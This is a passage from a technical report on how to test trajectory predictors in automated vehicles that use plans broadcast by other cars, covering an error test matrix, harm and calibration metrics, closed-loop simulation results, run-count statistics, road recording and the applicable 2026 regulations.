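In many scenes, the forecast improved when the researchers removed the map. They suspect that the networks had not learned how the map and the traffic are really related. Scenes in which a wrong plan improves the forecast are also worth examining, because they may reveal a similar problem.

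### A test matrix

The matrix below covers the errors described in earlier sections and the short histories from the benchmark. Some levels, such as the 40% message loss and the two-second delay, are close to measured values. The others are judgements, which developers should replace once they have recorded errors from real senders.

| Error | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost messages, singly and in bursts | 10% | 40% | 80% |
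| Late message with a correct timestamp | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Clock error | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Sender brakes without updating its plan | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Wrong speed (β) | 0.95 or 1.05 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Wrong route | Next lane | Motorway exit | Right-angled turn |
| Constant position offset | 0.5 m | 2 m | 5 m |
| Position jitter (standard deviation) | 0.5 m | 2 m | 5 m |
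| Wrong heading | 0.5° | 3° | 90° |
| Short history | 1 s | 0.5 s | One position |
| Plan matched to the wrong car | Car behind | Car in the next lane | Oncoming car |
| Deliberately false plan | Speed 5% too high | A stop that never happens | A vehicle that does not exist |

Developers should run each of the 36 combinations with 10%, 50% and 100% of vehicles sending data, which makes 108 runs. They should also do one clean run at each share and one run in no-cooperation mode, for a total of 112. On the 39,472 Argoverse validation scenes that Strohbeck and colleagues used, the 112 runs would require about 4.4 million forecasts, which would take roughly a day of computing at 20 milliseconds each.

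If only 10% of vehicles send data, the target vehicle is a sender in about a tenth of the scenes, so errors in the path it reports would hardly affect the average across all scenes. Two more sets of runs would avoid this, one in which only the target sends data and one in which only the car ahead of it does.

Errors can also reinforce each other, as in the earlier example of a late plan with the wrong speed. Testing every pair would take too long, but developers should at least test delay together with wrong speed, and lost messages during braking.

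### Finding the level at which shared data does harm

A forecast from corrupted data will usually look bad beside one from clean data. But when the vehicle rejects a message, it falls back to no-cooperation mode, so that is the more useful comparison. For each scene and error level:

harm = forecast error with corrupted data − forecast error in no-cooperation mode

Shared data helps as long as it reduces the prediction error averaged over many scenes. The receiver would do better to reject the data once its errors are large enough to bring that reduction to zero.

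Published figures allow a rough estimate for planned trajectories in the Ulm design, where a broadcast plan replaces the forecast for its sender. With nothing shared, the network's top-1 forecast was off by an average of 3.1 m after three seconds. A plan with a larger error than this is worse than the forecast it replaces. For a car that planned to hold 15 m/s for three seconds, any one of these faults would be enough:

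- a position offset of 3.1 m
- a delay of 0.21 seconds, if the receiver reads the plan as new
- unannounced braking at 0.7 m/s²
- a speed 7% below or above the plan

The true limits are probably lower, because a car driving steadily is easier to forecast than the average target. To measure them, developers have to score the senders' plans as if they were forecasts.

The average can also hide scenes in which shared data made a good forecast worse. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides errors made with shared sensor data into two types. An error is "misleading" if the vehicle would have been right on its own, and "miscorrected" if the vehicle was already wrong and the shared data failed to help. In simulated drives with position errors, each additional misleading error in a road user's location raised the odds of a collision or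 other driving violation by about 17%.

The same distinction would be useful for forecasts. In the Ulm experiments, using the target's own path reduced the miss rate from 10.4% to 4.1%. The paths may have corrected 6.3% of the forecasts and caused no new misses, or they may have corrected 8.3% and caused new misses in 2%, about 790 scenes. Strohbeck and colleagues did not report how many forecasts changed in each direction.

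### Scores that reveal dangerous errors

Suppose that in 1,000 test scenes, shared data reduces the top-1 final error by 0.3 m in 980 scenes and increases it by 8 m in the other 20. The average error falls by 0.13 m, but the planner receives a dangerous forecast in one scene out of 50. The best-of-six scores might not get worse.

Developers should report the average error for the worst 1% of scenes as well as for all scenes, using the most probable (top-1) forecast in both cases. They should then watch recordings of the worst scenes, because the errors in them often share a cause, such as a particular junction layout.

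Testers should also report scores separately for each forecast period, because extra data can improve long-term forecasts while worsening the short-term ones, which matter most when a planner decides whether to brake. Wu and colleagues tested the V2VNet predictor with sensor data from one other car and then from two. Adding the second car reduced the five-second minADE from 3.56 m to 2.91 m but increased the one-second minADE from 0.54 m to 0.76 m. They suspect that the additional data disturbed the short-term forecasts.

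The off-road rate detects forecasts that no driver would follow. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that counts a trajectory if at least one of its points lies off the road. Weighting each trajectory by its probability would make the rate more relevant to a planner, since an off-road trajectory with a probability of 60% does more harm than one with 1%. The survey also describes a collision rate, the share of scenes in which a forecast trajectory hits a neighbouring road user.

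Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right. If a network gives many manoeuvres a probability of 70%, about 70% of them should happen. Developers can add up the probabilities of all candidates that follow the same manoeuvre, group the results by probability and calculate

calibration error = Σ over groups (share of forecasts in the group × |average probability − observed frequency|)

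Suppose that in 1,000 scenes a car's shared path goes straight on, and the network gives a 98% probability that the car will do so. If 70 of the cars turn, the calibration error is only 0.05, but the planner was using a prediction that implied 20 turns. Developers should calculate this error separately for scenes with and without shared data, because averaging them together could hide the network's overconfidence when it receives shared paths.

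Hagenus and colleagues also recommend testing on slices of the data, such as particular manoeuvres, places or levels of danger. To test dangerous situations, developers can select scenes in which two vehicles would collide within a few seconds if they kept their current speeds. Tests of shared plans need additional slices, including targets hidden from the ego vehicle and cars directly behind a sender.

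### Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop test can distinguish harmless forecast errors from dangerous ones because the ego vehicle drives according to its forecasts and the simulated traffic reacts. A 5 m error may have no consequences on an empty road, while a 1 m error can cause a crash at a narrow merge.

Guo and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test robustness to faulty shared lidar data. They kept only routes that the ego vehicle completed without violations when its perception was perfect, so that any failure would come from perception. A simulated roadside unit, always close to the vehicle, sent it sensor data. In some runs, this data was 0.5 to 1 second late. In others, the unit's position was wrong by up to 0.6 m in each direction and its orientation by up to 0.6°.

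The table shows the driving score for four ways of combining the data. A vehicle that completes every route without a violation scores 100.

| System | Undisturbed | Delay | Position and orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 69.1 | – | – |

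Three of the eight disturbed results are below the ego vehicle's score without shared data. A developer who chose a system by its undisturbed score would have picked V2X-ViT, which had the worst score with delayed data.

In one collision, the delayed data did not show a car approaching from the side at a junction. In another, the position error put a hidden pedestrian in the wrong place, and the ego vehicle braked too late. With undisturbed data, the vehicle avoided both collisions.

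The differences between systems are uncertain because the test was small. All the published collision rates are multiples of 1/19, which suggests that only 19 routes remained. For V2X-ViT, delay increased the number of routes with a collision from five to eight. Even if no other route's outcome changed, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided a quarter of the time. The test also used shared sensor data, and delays and position errors may affect shared plans differently.

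#### A planner that relies on promises

*Connectivity Enhanced Safe Neural Network Planner for Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when connected vehicles do not behave as announced. In the simulation, the ego vehicle plans to change lanes at about 30 m/s. Connected cars ahead in the target lane announce that they will not brake harder than 0.5 m/s² unless their own safety requires it. A car without a radio suddenly brakes in front of them.

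The planner checks at every step whether the ego vehicle could still return to its lane in the worst case that the promises allow. When all cars behaved as promised, there were no collisions. With three connected cars and sudden braking at 4 m/s², 99.8% of lane changes succeeded, compared with 71% for a planner that did not use shared data.

The researchers then had ten connected cars break their promises at random, each with a fixed probability in every control period, the short interval after which the planner recalculates. No collisions occurred when this probability was at most 20% and the car without a radio braked at less than 5 m/s². Collision risk generally increased with more broken promises and harder braking.

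These violations were probably easier to handle than real ones, because they occurred at random and independently in each control period. With a 20% chance of violation per period, the chance that a car breaks its promise ten times in a row is about one in ten million, whereas a car with a software fault might break it continuously. Liu and colleagues also did not test late or lost messages. They tested a planner, so their results do not show how a neural predictor would respond to a broken promise.

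A closed-loop test of shared plans should include faults that last for the whole manoeuvre and some that start halfway through a lane change or merge, when the ego vehicle has the fewest ways to avoid a collision.

### How many runs are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, follows from setting this chance to 5%:

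*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure would raise this limit to 0.16%, and three failures would raise it to 0.26%. With only 19 routes and no collisions, the developer could be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below 15%.

An upper limit of 0.1% on the collision rate per merge is still high. A car that made 20 such merges a day could have a collision every 50 days. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 test runs without a collision.

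The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a developer simulates 30 junctions at 100 slightly different speeds each, a weakness may affect all the runs at a junction or none of them, so the 3,000 runs provide less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would.

The limit also applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. Suppose that in only 1% of the 3,000 runs, a car turns although its shared path goes straight. No failures in those 30 runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% in that situation. On a road where many drivers ignore their navigation, the overall failure rate could be far above 0.1%. The test therefore needs enough runs of each critical scenario.

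### Real radios and a real vehicle

In simulation, developers usually choose the message delay and loss rate. With real radios, both vary as vehicles move and compete for the channel. Developers who don't yet have test vehicles can get realistic values from CooperScene, a dataset by Wu and colleagues whose 24 scenes include radio measurements synchronised to the sensor data. They can replay the measured losses and delays in a corruption sweep instead of dropping messages at a constant rate.

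The researchers tested V2VNet, which shares sensor features between vehicles, first with an unlimited network and then at the speed of the real radios. With the unlimited network, its detection accuracy rose from 0.55 with one partner car to 0.75 with two partner cars and a roadside unit. At the speed of the real radios, adding the same partners lowered accuracy from 0.25 to 0.23, because a single frame took more than a minute to arrive.

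Shared plans need much less network capacity than the data V2VNet shares. The largest intent-sharing packets in the Michigan tests were 1,231 bytes, while V2VNet sent 10 megabytes per partner. Plans would therefore avoid the worst of these delays, but they could still arrive late or not at all.

CooperScene's listed contents do not include broadcast plans, so developers testing the use of shared plans would have to substitute the cars' recorded future movements. The first release labels only cars, so it cannot be used to test forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers arranged for the cars to meet at each location, so the scenes do not show how often such encounters happen in normal traffic.

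Developers can reproduce wrong or missing data on a test track. One car broadcasts its plans and then brakes, turns or changes speed without sending an update, while the ego vehicle records the messages it receives and its own forecasts. Developers can also block the sender's satellite antenna so that its reported position drifts realistically. When a collision is possible, a foam target or a simulated vehicle can replace the other car, as in the car-following experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

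These tests should measure the whole delay from when the sender changes its plan to when the ego vehicle changes its own. Besides radio delay, this includes the time the sender takes to create the message and the time the receiver takes to verify the signature, run its checks and update the forecast.

### Recording forecasts on the road

Before the ego vehicle uses shared plans to drive on public roads, it can process them in the background. It runs the predictor twice, with and without cooperative inputs, and records both sets of forecasts. Meanwhile, either a human drives or the planner uses only the forecasts made without cooperative inputs. A few seconds later, the vehicle's sensors show where each road user went, so a computer can score the forecasts without manual labelling.

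This would provide the missing measurement of how far vehicles depart from the plans they broadcast. It would also show how often the receiver's checks reject plans from honest senders. Developers can then adjust the levels in the test matrix and repeat the sweeps.

Predictions for hidden road users are harder to score because the ego vehicle's sensors may never detect them. A sender's later messages give its estimated path, but they may contain the same position error as its plan. If both are 2 m too far to the left, the plan will appear accurate. Developers need roadside sensors or a test car with very accurate positioning to find such errors.

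Collecting enough data could take a long time. If the ego vehicle meets 200 cars an hour and 1% of them send plans, it would need 1,500 hours to meet 3,000 senders. Recording thousands of plans from the same few cars would be quicker but much less informative, because those cars may all run the same software.

Recorded forecasts also cannot show how traffic would have reacted to different driving. For example, if the planner waited when the forecast with shared plans would have allowed the ego vehicle to merge, there is no record of whether the car behind would have braked. Developers can recreate such scenes in simulation.

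### What standards and regulations require

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, takes effect in the countries that belong to the agreement behind it, except those that object or opt out, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that belong to a different agreement, and each must incorporate it into its own rules.

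The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after deployment than on fixed tests with pass marks. A co-chair of the working group that drafted them explained this in March 2026, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, which roughly correspond to the last three stages described here.

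The rules do not appear to cover shared data. In spring 2026, the working group discussed subjects missing from the original versions, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "connectivity considerations" among them. It also reports that final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. A manufacturer whose vehicles use shared plans would still have to show that those vehicles drive safely, but it will probably have to choose the error levels and pass criteria itself.

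The EU has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current version dates from March 2026.

Two international standards can help structure the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation, for example when a predictor relies on a shared plan that was correct when sent but is now outdated. The standard calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, and each row of the test matrix could serve as one. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data and testing. Deliberately false plans are mainly a cybersecurity matter, which a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers.

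### Pass criteria

The criteria below combine the evidence on errors, training and checks. The numbers are starting points that a developer would have to justify for the particular vehicle and roads.

| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| No cooperative inputs | The predictor is as accurate as one trained without them |
| Errors within the range measured on the road | Top-1 error, miss rate, off-road rate and calibration error are no worse than in no-cooperation mode, in every slice |
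| Worst 1% of scenes | The average top-1 final error is at most 0.5 m higher than in no-cooperation mode |
| Larger errors | The checks reject the data, and the forecasts return to the no-cooperation level within one second |
| Error types absent from training | The same limits apply as for errors measured on the road |
| Closed-loop simulation | No collisions in 3,000 independent runs of each critical scenario, and no more unnecessary braking than in no-cooperation mode |
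| Test track | The measured delays and losses are within the range of the test matrix |
| Recording on the road | Senders' errors are within the range of the test matrix |

The criterion for larger errors will be hard to meet because a position check can take up to two seconds to detect gentle braking, as the earlier example showed. A developer who cannot detect such errors faster has to show in closed-loop simulation that the planner leaves enough room for the delay.

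If a predictor fails one of the last two criteria, the earlier tests did not cover the errors that occur in practice. The developer then has to extend the matrix and repeat the tests, though the predictor is not necessarily unsafe.

Developers should set the criteria before the first run so that they are not tempted to adjust them to fit the results. They should also reserve some scenes and error types for a final test. A team that reruns the same tests after every change will gradually tune the network to them, and the scores will then overstate how well the network handles new errors.
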